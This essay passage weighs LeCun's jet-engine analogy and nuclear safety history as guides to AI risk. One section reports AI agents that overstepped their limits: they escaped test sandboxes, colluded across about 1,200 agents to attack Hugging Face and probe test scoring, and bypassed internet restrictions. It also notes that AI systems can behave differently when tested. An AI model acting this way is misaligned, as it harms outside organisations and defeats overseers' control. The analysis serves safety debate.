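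If people can't safely learn by trying and don't know enough to plan, they can still wait. Tegmark argued for this in 2025, defending a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support for it and a scientific consensus that it would be safe. He said it would be much better to use controllable AI tools in the meantime and build superintelligence safely in twenty years than to rush and build it in three. Wildavsky would have replied that waiting harms people too, such as patients who die before a cure arrives. Tegmark expects the tools to provide many of the benefits anyway. The harm from delay depends on how many cures need superintelligence, which nobody knows.

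## Will AI become safe the way jet engines did?

Tegmark fears that people may get only one attempt at superintelligent AI, but Yann LeCun expects them to get as many as they need. LeCun won the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but he doesn't share their worries about AI. He has since left Meta to found AMI Labs. For years he has compared AI with the jet engine.

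At a press event in Paris in June 2023, LeCun said people were anxious because they couldn't imagine how a technology that doesn't exist yet could be safe. He compared this to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). The following week, at the Munk Debate in Toronto, he and Melanie Mitchell argued against Tegmark and Bengio that AI research posed no existential threat. Before the debate, he told The Hub that making AI safe was "just another engineering problem".

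He elaborated that year in a TIME interview, *Yann LeCun*. He said that people who predict disaster imagine someone switching on a superintelligent system with a slight mistake in it and immediately losing control. He compared this to supposing that engineers would build the first transatlantic jet, put a thousand people in it without a test flight and hope it didn't blow up. Anyone can imagine hundreds of ways for a turbojet to fail, he said, but designing one that doesn't takes real expertise.

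In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* (March 2024), LeCun said that nobody had discovered a general principle of turbojet safety and that engineers had refined the designs for decades. He expected AI to improve in the same way, with designers correcting its safeguards whenever it did something unexpected. He called it "ridiculous" to think that one slight error would kill everyone.

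LeCun makes three independent claims here. He thinks that it is too early to ask how to make human-level AI safe, that gradual refinement will make it safe once people can build it, and that the mistakes along the way will be small enough to correct.

### Asking in 1930

LeCun's choice of 1930 is awkward because Frank Whittle, a young officer in the Royal Air Force, applied for a patent on a turbojet that January. Whittle first ran an engine in April 1937. It accelerated out of control, even after he had closed the fuel valve, because leaked fuel had collected inside. He had spent seven years on the idea and still found the fault only by running the engine. This partly supports LeCun, since detailed safety work usually does have to wait until there is something to work on.

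But aviation had set up safety institutions before the jet engine. Britain had official air accident investigators from 1915, and a US law of 1926 introduced licences for pilots and certificates for aircraft. Nobody had to understand turbojets to set these up, and they were already in place when jet airliners began to crash. Similarly, we could decide now who will investigate AI accidents and who can order a developer to stop, even if it is too early to design the safeguards for human-level AI.

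LeCun's forecasts also make 1930 seem less distant than he intended. In May 2024 a researcher leaving OpenAI wrote that people urgently needed to work out how to control AI much smarter than themselves. According to Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*, LeCun replied that they first needed the beginning of a design for something smarter than a house cat. In a follow-up that appears in the Decision Management Community's *Yann LeCun*, he moved the comparison back to 1925 and said AI would take years to match cats and more years to match people.

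A year later, in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), a conversation with Nicholas Thompson of *The Atlantic*, LeCun said AI might match or surpass people in nearly every domain within ten years, though he thought it would probably take longer. Whittle's engine first flew in May 1941, eleven years after he applied for the patent. If the ten-year estimate is right, human-level AI may now be about as far off as jet flight was when Whittle applied.

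LeCun would answer that nobody has the equivalent of Whittle's patent, because large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, can't lead to human-level intelligence. He may be right, but he also told The Hub that these models are "intrinsically unsafe" and bet that more controllable systems would replace them within five years, by mid-2028. In 2026 the leading companies were still building on language models and giving them more to do. If LeCun is wrong and these models can lead to human-level intelligence, then by his own account people are scaling up an unsafe design, and it isn't too early to worry about that.

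### Decades of refinement

TIME's editors inserted a note into LeCun's answer about airliners, pointing out that thousands of passengers had died during the trial and error that led to today's safety record. LeCun's account of careful engineering had left this out, though he hadn't denied it.

In 2024 Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT estimated that one airline passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977, compared with one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. The risk fell by a factor of 39, halving roughly every nine years, so a decade of progress at that rate would only about halve it. AI developers may make their systems safer more quickly, because they can change software much faster than engineers can redesign an engine. But LeCun can't both count on decades of refinement and expect human-level AI in ten years, unless he thinks that refinement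 will be much quicker this time or that developers will hold their systems back until it is finished.

Refinement can also fail for a while even when engineers try hard. The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952. In January 1954 one broke up near the island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline grounded its Comets while engineers modified the parts they suspected, and flights resumed on 23 March. On 8 April another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21.

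Investigators then put a Comet in a tank of water and raised and lowered its cabin pressure to imitate repeated flights, until the metal cracked from fatigue. De Havilland had done similar tests before the Comet entered service, but on a section of cabin it had already put under unusually high pressure, which happened to make the metal last longer. The engines did not cause either crash. But jets let airliners fly higher, which put more strain on the cabin, so a better engine had exposed a weakness in another part of the aircraft.

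This makes it harder to accept LeCun's 2024 slogan that "a better turbojet is also a safer turbojet". He said General Electric had no separate group for turbojet safety because the whole design is about safety, and concluded that AI needs no special provisions for safety either. His description of good engineering is close to what Russell meant about bridges, and he is right that a safety department can't rescue a bad design.

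The jet engine analogy leaves out everyone in aviation who checks the engineers' work. Before an engine maker can sell a new design in the US, for example, it has to break off a fan blade at full speed and show that the casing holds the pieces. Manufacturers might well run tests like this anyway, but they don't decide whether an engine has passed.

Thompson said in 2025 that aviation is among the most heavily regulated industries in the world, whereas AI has hardly any regulation. LeCun replied that AI for medical diagnosis or driving also has to pass tests and get official approval, and that chatbots don't because the risk of major harm from them is tiny. His reply is reasonable for products with a definite use, but weaker for general systems, because the evidence that their risk is tiny comes largely from the companies that sell them.

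In the same conversation LeCun said an AI system was about as likely to do something dangerous to people as the next jetliner you board is to blow up. He was talking about future systems built to his own design, and he gave no calculation. Even if he's right, a small risk per use can add up. If one use in ten million harmed somebody, and people used a system a billion times a day, which is plausible for a popular chatbot, it would harm someone a hundred times a day. Airlines can tolerate odds like these partly because there are far fewer flights and one crash doesn't cause others.

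LeCun's design is meant to make such harm nearly impossible. The system would have an objective and a set of hard-wired guardrails, which are conditions that its actions must satisfy. In symbols, it considers each possible action *a*, predicts the result *s(a)*, and chooses the action with the highest score

*U*(*s*(*a*)), provided that *gᵢ*(*s*(*a*)) ≤ 0 for every guardrail *i*

For instance, if one guardrail limits the force a robot may use near people, *g* is the predicted force minus the limit, and the robot can't choose any action that makes *g* positive. LeCun calls this safe by construction, and it has an advantage over a language model, which only tends to follow its instructions.

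But the guarantee applies only to the result the robot predicts. If the robot fails to predict that somebody will step in front of it, it can satisfy every guardrail and still hit them. The guardrails also have to cover everything that matters, so Russell's worry about omissions applies here too. LeCun told TIME that writing them would be somewhat like writing laws for people. People still find loopholes in laws after thousands of years of lawmaking.

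He admitted to Thompson that choosing the guardrails was "not a solved problem", and he said on Fridman's podcast that there would be no mathematical proof that a system was safe. He plans to correct guardrails after they fail. *Munk Debate on AI*, a commentary on the Toronto debate, suggests that this kind of empirical, step-by-step approach may be the most realistic one available, and that may well be right. But the approach makes his second claim depend on his third, because designers can correct a guardrail only if its failure leaves them able to.

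### Safe technologies are a selected sample

The jet engine example is also subject to survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a whole class by the members that succeeded. People fly in jets because jets became safe. If they hadn't, LeCun could not have used them as his example.

Suppose people invent a hundred technologies. Sixty become safe and forty stay dangerous, and people abandon thirty of the dangerous ones. Of the seventy still in use, sixty, or 86%, are safe. Someone who looks only at those seventy may expect the next invention to have an 86% chance of becoming safe, when the true figure is 60%.

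The objection does most damage to an argument that LeCun often uses alongside the jet engine. He told Fridman that newspapers had once warned that electricity would kill everyone and that train passengers wouldn't be able to breathe above 50 kilometres an hour, and he recommended the Pessimist Archive, a website that collects such clippings. A collection of failed warnings can't show how often warnings fail. It leaves out the doctors who objected to leaded petrol in the 1920s and were right. (Drivers somewhere in the world could still buy it until 2021.)

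Even the successes he cites are mixed. He likes to compare AI with the printing press, which the Catholic Church and the Ottoman Empire resisted, but he told Fridman that printing had also led to about 200 years of religious conflict in Europe. According to the French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he dismissed fears about AI and security in a 2026 talk at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, by saying that email had brought spam and scams and that people had fixed them. Filters do catch most spam, but scams persist, and the FBI recorded about $2.8 billion of losses to business email fraud in 2024.

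This objection applies less to the jet engine, because LeCun uses it mainly to explain how engineers make something safe. That explanation could be correct even if many other technologies had failed. LeCun has also addressed the failures. He told The Hub that in the 1950s people seriously considered nuclear-powered cars, and that the US government paid for Project Orion, a plan to drive spacecraft with nuclear explosions. He said people gave up both because they were too dangerous, and would give up AI too if they couldn't make it safe.

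So his full claim is that technologies either become safe or disappear, and abandoned ones count in its favour. Evidence against it has to come from technologies that stayed both dangerous and popular, and there are plenty of those. Cigarettes kill millions of people a year. Road accidents kill more than a million, although cars are much safer than they were. People keep a dangerous technology when it is useful or addictive, or when the harm falls on somebody else. Governments keep nuclear weapons largely because other governments have them. AI is useful, and companies and countries are competing over it, so it is more like these technologies than like the nuclear car, which hardly anybody needed.

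A fairer sample would have to include technologies chosen before anyone knew how they would turn out. A historian could take every new technology that official committees examined in 1930 and follow each one to the present. This would be worth doing, but it would involve awkward decisions, such as whether the jet engine is a technology or only a part of aviation, and whether cars count as safe because each mile driven has become safer or as dangerous because so many people die.

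But we couldn't learn much about extinction risk even from a perfect sample. If a hundred technologies had each carried a 3% chance of ending humanity, there would still be about a 5% chance that none of them did. A clean record is therefore weak evidence that the risk from the next technology is much below 3%. It's weaker still because, as Tegmark pointed out to Ball, nobody would be left to debate the question if an extinction had happened. So the record can't settle the disagreement between Tegmark and LeCun over whether AI is likely to be the exception.

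### Forecasts that count the fire brigade

A city with a good fire brigade and strict building rules loses few houses to fire. An outsider might see the low losses and conclude that fire isn't much of a problem there, but the fire chief knows why they are low and would be alarmed if the council used them as a reason to cut the brigade.

Forecasts about AI can lead to the same confusion. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 20% if developers neglect safety and 1% if they work hard at it. A forecaster who expects them to work hard can honestly say 1%. But it would be a mistake to use that forecast to argue that the work isn't important, because the work is what reduces the chance from 20% to 1%.

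LeCun comes close to making this mistake. He told The Hub that making AI safe would be a "difficult, arduous engineering project", and he plainly expects people to do it. So when he estimates that the danger is low, he is already assuming a lot of safety work. But he also dismisses many of the people who want more of it as naive or paranoid, and he has said that AI needs no special provisions for safety.

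He could reply that engineers will do the necessary work as part of building something people want to buy, as Pinker also expects, and that warnings about extinction don't help them. This claim about what motivates engineers and companies could be true, but the safety of jet engines doesn't establish it, because manufacturers did that work under scrutiny from regulators and accident investigators.

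### The breaches of 2026

LeCun gave The Hub several reasons why mistakes with AI would stay small. He said progress would be gradual, and early systems would run in a sandbox, an isolated environment where developers could watch them and turn them off. Well-meaning people would have better AI than bad actors. In 2026, some of these safeguards were tested on real systems.

That July OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents got out of the test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files,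 and about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the main purpose was to find out how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers.

The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. An off switch is little help when the operator takes a week to learn that its agents need to be shut off.

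OpenAI's rival Anthropic had the same problem. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). In September it disclosed a fourth incident (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, 2026).

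LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that such incidents were "totally preventable" and that the sandboxes had been "leaky and horribly designed". He said the agents had done exactly what people asked them to do.

LeCun is probably right about the sandboxes, and METR's finding fits his view that AI systems have no natural urge to dominate anyone. But his last remark supports Russell more than him. Nobody at OpenAI wanted the agents to attack Hugging Face. If the agents were only doing what people had asked, then the objective permitted something its makers would never have approved, and Russell has been warning about this since 2014. The attack also doesn't fit LeCun's picture of good people's AI holding off bad people's AI, since the agents belonged to a company that was trying to measure a danger.

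Even if a failure is preventable, developers may not prevent it. De Havilland could have prevented the Comet crashes with a better test. Air accident investigators assume that most crashes are preventable and ask why nobody prevented the one they are investigating. In 2023 LeCun offered sandboxes as a reason for confidence, but three years later some of the world's best-funded developers had built sandboxes that leaked. Whether developers can be relied on to build a sound sandbox therefore matters more than whether one is possible.

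The companies' next steps support LeCun better. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI describes pausing part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier kinds of training for several weeks. No deaths were reported from the breaches. Developers had found a failure, survived it and changed their practices, much as LeCun says engineers do.

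It happened again on 20 September, when an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got past the limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other work in which its most capable models use tools until it was confident in additional safeguards, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press linked this pause to earlier incidents, in which agents had probed US government websites. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had also dropped an October release because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits.

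The September incident came 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, and the second Comet crash came 16 days after the airline resumed flights. In both cases people had stopped, fixed what they thought was wrong and restarted before dealing with the whole problem. OpenAI's second failure was much smaller than its first, as far as anyone has reported, so the company's new safeguards may have helped, but two incidents are too few to tell.

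In these events, AI agents harmed outsiders while they were still being tested. That counts most clearly against the assumption, in LeCun's picture of the untested jet, that testing is safe and risk begins when passengers board. Aviation has long had rules for the risks of testing. US regulations require pilots to test aircraft over open water or thinly populated areas, so that a failure harms as few people as possible. An approval system that examined only finished AI products, like the ones LeCun described to Thompson, would have missed the attack on Hugging Face.

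The breaches are much weaker evidence about extinction. They were warnings that developers could learn from, and developers did respond. But this was partly luck, because the agents happened to attack things that could be repaired. The breaches fit both the expectation that AI will give plenty of warning and the expectation that developers will lose control of their systems, since developers did lose control in a small way.

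LeCun used the jet analogy again in Seoul on 12 October 2026, saying that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets, according to the Korean news site iNews24. He also said that developers could adjust language models so that they don't give dangerous answers. This seems to conflict with his comment to Fridman in 2024 that critics were right to call such models uncontrollable, though an adjustment can reduce bad answers without eliminating them.

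His fallback argument has always been that if people find AI unsafe, they "just don't build it", as he said in Paris. OpenAI's cancelled release shows that a company will sometimes do this, but not that every company would. In November 2026 Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause in training the most advanced models, according to *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026). The entrepreneur Max Hodak objected that a ban on training would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state". If Hodak is right, a company that has decided to stop can easily do so, but getting all the others to stop would be very hard.

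## Was nuclear safety got right the first time?

People who want AI developers to prove a system safe before anyone uses it often cite nuclear power as a precedent. In a July 2024 talk, Russell asked for "an upfront proof as we do for medicines, and airplanes, and nuclear power plants". He wanted AI researchers to work as aircraft and reactor engineers do, and said their field then resembled "avant-garde cookery theater".

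Regulators now require a great deal of evidence before a nuclear plant can start up. But they adopted many of those requirements after accidents, so the rules don't show that anyone made reactors safe in advance. The way physicists started the first reactor is better evidence of that.

### The first reactor

On 2 December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team started Chicago Pile-1 under the stands of an old football stadium at the University of Chicago. It was a stack of graphite blocks, many with uranium inside. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the number of fissions in one generation divided by the number in the previous generation. The reaction dies away if *k* is below 1, holds steady at 1 and grows exponentially above 1.

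If every neutron came out at once, nobody could run a reactor. In a typical modern reactor, such a neutron takes about a ten-thousandth of a second to cause the next fission. If *k* rose to 1.001, there would be 10,000 generations in a second, each 0.1% larger than the last, and in that second the power would multiply by

1.001¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 22,000

Fortunately, about 0.65% of the neutrons from uranium-235 are released late, some by as much as a minute, because they come from fragments of the split nucleus that have to decay first. Physicists discovered these delayed neutrons in 1939. When *k* is 1.001, the prompt neutrons alone give a factor of only 1.001 × 0.9935 ≈ 0.994, so the reaction needs the delayed ones to grow. The power then takes most of a minute to double, which gives operators time to react. Once *k* passes about 1.0065, the prompt neutrons can sustain growth by themselves, and the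 power can multiply thousands of times before anyone can react.

Operators lower *k* by pushing in control rods, which contain a neutron absorber such as cadmium or boron. In most designs, the reaction also slows on its own as the reactor heats up, partly because hot uranium captures more neutrons without splitting.

Russell (2019) argued that beneficial machines would be far easier to control than merely intelligent ones, and compared the difference to that between nuclear power and nuclear explosions. The comparison may be too encouraging. Fermi could control his pile because of delayed neutrons, which occur naturally. AI researchers haven't found an equally convenient property of AI.

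Fermi still took careful precautions. His colleagues had measured more than a dozen smaller piles, none big enough to sustain a reaction, so they could predict when the full one would. On the day, George Weil pulled out the last control rod by hand in small steps, and after each one Fermi compared the neutron count with his calculation. Another rod would drop in automatically if the count rose too high. A physicist with an axe stood ready to cut the rope holding a third. Three men stood above the pile, ready to flood it with a cadmium solution. Late in the morning the automatic rod dropped in because its trigger was too sensitive, and Fermi sent everyone to lunch. That afternoon he took *k* slightly above 1 and kept the power to about half a watt.

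In *Paris AI Safety Breakfast #1*, Bello (2024) asked Russell about AI systems that can plan far ahead. Russell compared their developers to someone who wants to build a nuclear power station by piling up enriched uranium and has no idea how to stop it exploding. The physics is loose, since uranium enriched to the level most power stations need can't sustain a chain reaction in a dry heap. But Fermi's reactor really was a pile, and Fermi could have given several answers if asked how he would stop it exploding, while Russell thinks AI developers can't answer the equivalent question about their systems.

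Even so, Fermi's team ran the experiment in the middle of Chicago, without a radiation shield or a containment building. They had planned to use a site in the woods outside the city, but a labour dispute delayed construction there. Arthur Compton, who ran the project, didn't ask the university's president for permission. If the calculations had been wrong, many people who knew nothing about the experiment would have been in danger.

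Wartime physicists also correctly calculated, before the first bomb test, that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. The fear was that a bomb might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse, releasing heat that would spread the reaction. Even with assumptions that made ignition more likely, the physicists found that the hot gas would lose energy faster than fusion could supply it. Yet when Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote up the argument in 1946, a year after the test, they recommended further work because the argument was complicated and had too little experimental support.

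### What accidents taught

The same generation of physicists made fatal mistakes with dangers they understood well. At Los Alamos in August 1945, Harry Daghlian was stacking neutron-reflecting bricks around a plutonium core when he dropped one onto it. The burst of radiation killed him within a month. The following May, Louis Slotin was lowering a beryllium shell over the same core and holding the gap open with a screwdriver. The screwdriver slipped, and he died nine days later. The laboratory banned this kind of work by hand only after the second accident, and moved to remote-controlled machines with the operators a quarter of a mile away.

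American scientists made a different kind of error in the Castle Bravo test of 1954. They expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15. They had treated lithium-7, which made up most of the lithium in the bomb, as inert, but fast neutrons turned some of it into extra fusion fuel. More careful arithmetic wouldn't have helped, because the reaction wasn't in the calculation. The US made the danger zone several times larger for later tests.

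At Windscale in north-west England, two reactors made plutonium for British bombs. Their graphite stored energy as neutrons knocked its atoms out of place, and operators had to release that energy periodically by heating the core. In October 1957 they heated one core too much, partly because the thermometers weren't in the hottest places, and the uranium caught fire. Filters at the top of the chimney caught much of the radioactive dust. The physicist John Cockcroft had insisted on them late in construction, and staff had called them Cockcroft's Folly. Britain closed both reactors, and in 1959 Parliament introduced licensing and inspection for commercial reactors.

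SL-1 was a small US Army reactor in Idaho. In January 1961, during maintenance that required lifting the central control rod about 10 centimetres, one of the crew pulled it out by about 50. Nobody knows why. Within a few thousandths of a second the power rose to thousands of times its normal maximum, and the explosion killed all three men there. Designers have since followed a rule that a reactor must stay shut down even with its most effective rod fully out.

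Power stations have a further problem, because the fragments left by fission keep producing heat after the chain reaction stops. An hour after shutdown, a large reactor still gives off about 1.5% of its full heat output, or about 45 megawatts. If nobody removes that heat, the fuel melts. Most power reactors therefore have backup cooling and a containment building, a thick shell of steel and concrete meant to hold any radioactive material that escapes from the reactor.

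At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, the reactor shut down as it should after a pump failure, but a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The operators thought there was too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The containment held. Eighteen months earlier, a valve of the same kind had stuck open at a plant in Ohio. Operators there made the same mistake, but the reactor was at low power and no harm was done. An engineer at the reactor manufacturer had urged the company to warn other plants, but no warning reached Three Mile Island. After the accident, US companies trained operators on better simulators, redesigned control rooms and set up an institute to share what each plant learned.

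Russell told Bello that the operators at Chernobyl in 1986 were "kind of red teaming it", meaning that they were deliberately testing how the reactor behaved under bad conditions. He said he didn't know all the details, but his description is roughly right. The operators wanted to know whether a turbine that was slowing down could power the pumps until diesel generators started, and they had disabled several safety systems for the test. They had also pulled out nearly all the control rods to keep the power up. In that design, *k* rose when the cooling water boiled, instead of falling. When someone pressed the shutdown button, the rods' graphite tips went in first and raised *k* further. The reactor exploded, and it had no containment building strong enough to hold the debris.

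Soviet engineers had noticed the effect of the rod tips at another plant in 1983, but nobody had made the danger clear to Chernobyl's operators. After the accident, engineers changed the rods and fuel in the other reactors of that type. International advisers who reviewed the disaster introduced the term "safety culture", which Russell and Pinker later argued about.

At Fukushima in March 2011, an earthquake cut off the grid, and the reactors shut down correctly. Then a tsunami about 14 metres high reached the plant, which was designed for waves of less than 6 metres, and flooded most of the diesel generators. Three cores melted. In 2008 staff at the plant's owner, TEPCO, had estimated that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible, but the company hadn't built defences against one. Operators in many countries have since stored portable pumps and generators out of reach of floods, and Japan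 created a regulator independent of the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

Nuclear engineers didn't get safety right the first time, except in a few cases where they had seen the danger and could calculate their safety margin. At Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, someone had described the failure before it happened. These accidents are weaker evidence for trial and error than they seem, because people had the information they needed but didn't use it until after a disaster.

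### The odds of a meltdown

In 1969 Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer, asked how safe a technology has to be. He estimated that people accept about a thousand times as much risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, as from those imposed on them. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) traces modern risk thresholds to Starr's work on nuclear power.

A threshold is of little use unless someone can estimate the risk. The Rasmussen report of 1975, which the MIT engineer Norman Rasmussen directed for the US government, was the first full attempt to do this for power reactors. His team started with possible failures, such as a burst pipe, and traced what would follow from each under every combination of safety systems working or failing. They then multiplied the probabilities along each path. This method is called probabilistic risk assessment.

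Suppose a plant loses grid power once in 20 years. It has two diesel generators, each of which fails to start one time in 100, and when both fail the crew has a one-in-five chance of not restoring power before the core melts. If the failures are independent, the yearly chance of a meltdown by this path is

0.05 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.000001

or one in a million. Now suppose that once in a thousand years a flood knocks out the grid and both generators together. That path gives 0.001 × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000, which is 200 times as likely. An analyst who forgets the flood will get a reassuring answer that is almost entirely wrong, and Fukushima's generators failed in just this way.

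Rasmussen's team put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Reviewers in 1978 approved of the method but found that the team had greatly understated the uncertainty. In January 1979, two months before the accident at Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) withdrew its support for the report's optimistic summary. The team's account of how reactors might fail was more useful than its estimate of the overall risk. It found that small leaks and human error mattered more than the large pipe breaks that regulators worried about most, and the accident at Three Mile Island was a small leak made worse by human error.

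The historical record gives a rough check. By about 2024 the world's power reactors had run for some 20,000 reactor-years, and five cores had suffered severe damage: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. The rate is therefore 1 in 4,000 reactor-years. The Fukushima meltdowns had a single cause, so it may be fairer to count them as one accident, which makes three accidents in total, or about 1 in 6,700. These figures exclude Windscale and SL-1, which were not commercial power reactors. They also exclude cases where a small part of a core melted, such as Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966 and Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980. Adding those three to the five damaged cores gives eight, or 1 in 2,500.

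| Measure | Frequency per reactor-year |
|---|---|
| Five severely damaged cores | 1 in 4,000 |
| Three accidents | about 1 in 6,700 |
| NRC goal for core damage | 1 in 10,000 |
| Rasmussen's estimate for a core melting | about 1 in 20,000 |
| International target for core damage in new plants | 1 in 100,000 |
| Russell's figure for an acceptable meltdown risk | 1 in 10 million |

Reactors seem to have done worse than the NRC's goal, but the evidence for this is weak. If every reactor had met the goal exactly, the expected number of accidents in 20,000 reactor-years would have been two, and there would still have been about a 32% chance of three or more. The average also mixes old designs with new ones, and Chernobyl's reactor with very different Western ones, so it doesn't show how safe a plant opening this year will be.

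Operators cannot show that they meet the stricter targets just by running plants. To be 95% confident that the risk of an accident is below *p* per reactor-year, they would need about 3/*p* reactor-years without one. For a risk of 1 in 100,000, that is 300,000 reactor-years, or fifteen times all the experience so far. Engineers therefore have to calculate the risk, and their estimates can be wrong if they forget to include something.

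Sources differ on the figure Russell uses. His *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025) gives one in 10 million per year as an acceptable chance of a meltdown. Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026) reports him saying that European plants have to keep their risk of failure below that level. Koch, describing his views in The New World, gives one in a million instead. The figures may refer to different events. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* gives one in a million as a limit for radioactive release beyond the plant, while Britain's regulator uses one in 10 million as an objective for accidents that kill at least 100 people. If the true chance of a meltdown had been one in 10 million per reactor per year, the chance of even one meltdown in 20,000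 reactor-years would have been about one in 500.

### Reactors and AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that drew lessons for AI from nuclear weapons or nuclear power. Critics of the comparison mostly point out that AI is software, has countless uses and comes mainly from private companies. Hatz replies that differences can be informative too, because they can show which nuclear policies wouldn't work for AI. That seems right for broad lessons. But the proposal that AI developers calculate risks as reactor designers do depends on AI and reactors sharing the features that make the calculation possible.

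Both technologies can involve processes that amplify themselves. AI systems already write code that helps people build better AI. If each improvement led to more than one further improvement of the same size, progress would accelerate like a reaction with *k* above 1. Nobody can measure this factor for AI as Fermi measured *k*. AI also has delays that may give people time to react, because training a large model takes weeks or months and building a chip factory takes years. But these delays would matter much less if systems found ways to improve themselves through software alone.

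Containment has a similar purpose for reactors and AI, but it is much easier to assess for a reactor. Engineers know what pressure the building can withstand, and nothing inside is looking for a weak spot, as an AI agent might. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were supposed to be in an isolated test environment, but the limits on that environment failed.

The closest parallel is between nuclear operators and AI developers. At Chernobyl, a grid controller delayed the test by about nine hours, so it fell to a night shift that hadn't prepared for it. TEPCO would have had to spend a lot of money to protect against a tsunami that might never come. In testimony from December 2025, quoted in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI says when it*, Russell said the head of Google DeepMind had told him he was concerned that AI companies were in a race they couldn't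 pull out of. If they are, AI developers have the same reasons as TEPCO to put off expensive precautions, and perhaps stronger ones.

The comparison fails on the physics. Fermi had a theory from which he could calculate how far he was from danger, and instruments to check it. AI developers have neither. Russell gave Bello the example of programs that play the board game Go. The best have ratings of about 5,200, compared with about 3,800 for the best humans, yet ordinary amateurs can regularly beat them because the programs fail to recognise certain groups of stones. Their developers hadn't known about this weakness, which can't be inferred from a rating.

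Without a theory, it is also hard to know how much safety a backup adds. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) explains that two independent safeguards that each fail once in *n* times will fail together only once in *n*² times. It suggests that several AI models might check for malicious requests in this way. But models trained on similar data may well share blind spots and so fail together, as the Fukushima generators did when the site flooded.

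Finally, unlike uranium, an AI system can behave differently when it is being tested, and users can reword a harmful request until the system complies. A developer therefore can't treat past failures as a random sample of future ones.

### Safety by design

In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) say that the first reactors had inherent weaknesses, which engineers kept in check with added safety devices. Chernobyl then showed that such devices can fail, and engineers began a massive search for inherently safe designs. Aydin and colleagues think AI is still at the earlier stage, because developers first train a model on a vast amount of text, which gives it most of its abilities, and only afterwards train it to behave well. The researchers call the result "lipstick on a pig", because users can often get round the later training with a clever prompt.

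Aydin and colleagues instead propose putting values into the text from the start. For example, developers would give the model a first-person account of learning forestry from a kind grandfather who also teaches care for the land, rather than a bare encyclopedia entry. The model would meet simple ideas before complex ones, as a child does. The researchers hope that its knowledge and values would then be hard to separate.

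Russell made a similar complaint in New Delhi in February 2026, when he said that building capable systems first and bolting on safety later "just absolutely doesn't work", according to Mint. In his 2024 talk, he compared the usual approach to being handed an alien spaceship and told to make it safe. He wanted systems built in a way that guarantees their safety, so nobody would have to test them.

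The history is less tidy than Aydin and colleagues suggest. Designers were working on inherent safety long before Chernobyl. In 1956 Teller asked a group that included Freeman Dyson for a research reactor that would be safe even in inexperienced hands, and they designed one whose fuel quickly reduces *k* as it heats up. On 3 April 1986, three weeks before Chernobyl, engineers in Idaho turned off the cooling pumps of an experimental reactor, EBR-II, at full power, with its automatic shutdown disabled. The metal expanded in the heat, more neutrons escaped, and the reactor shut itself down without damage. (It was cooled by sodium, as in Russell's example of a failure mode.)

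Added devices also have a better record than the argument implies. The containment at Three Mile Island and the filters at Windscale both worked, and Chernobyl would probably have harmed far fewer people with a strong containment building. Most modern reactors combine a stable design with plenty of added protection. In October 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (Chen, 2026) reported that a former safety lead at OpenAI wanted "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" for releases of the most advanced models. That is closer to what nuclear engineers do than relying on design alone.

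The EBR-II engineers could predict the shutdown from how metal expands, and then confirm it. Aydin and colleagues have no comparable theory of how a model acquires values, and they offer their proposal as food for thought, without an experiment. They would probably use today's models to rewrite the training text, so any flaws in those models' values could end up in it. They accept that the method might not be enough by itself but could serve as one more layer of protection, and it seems well worth trying for that purpose.

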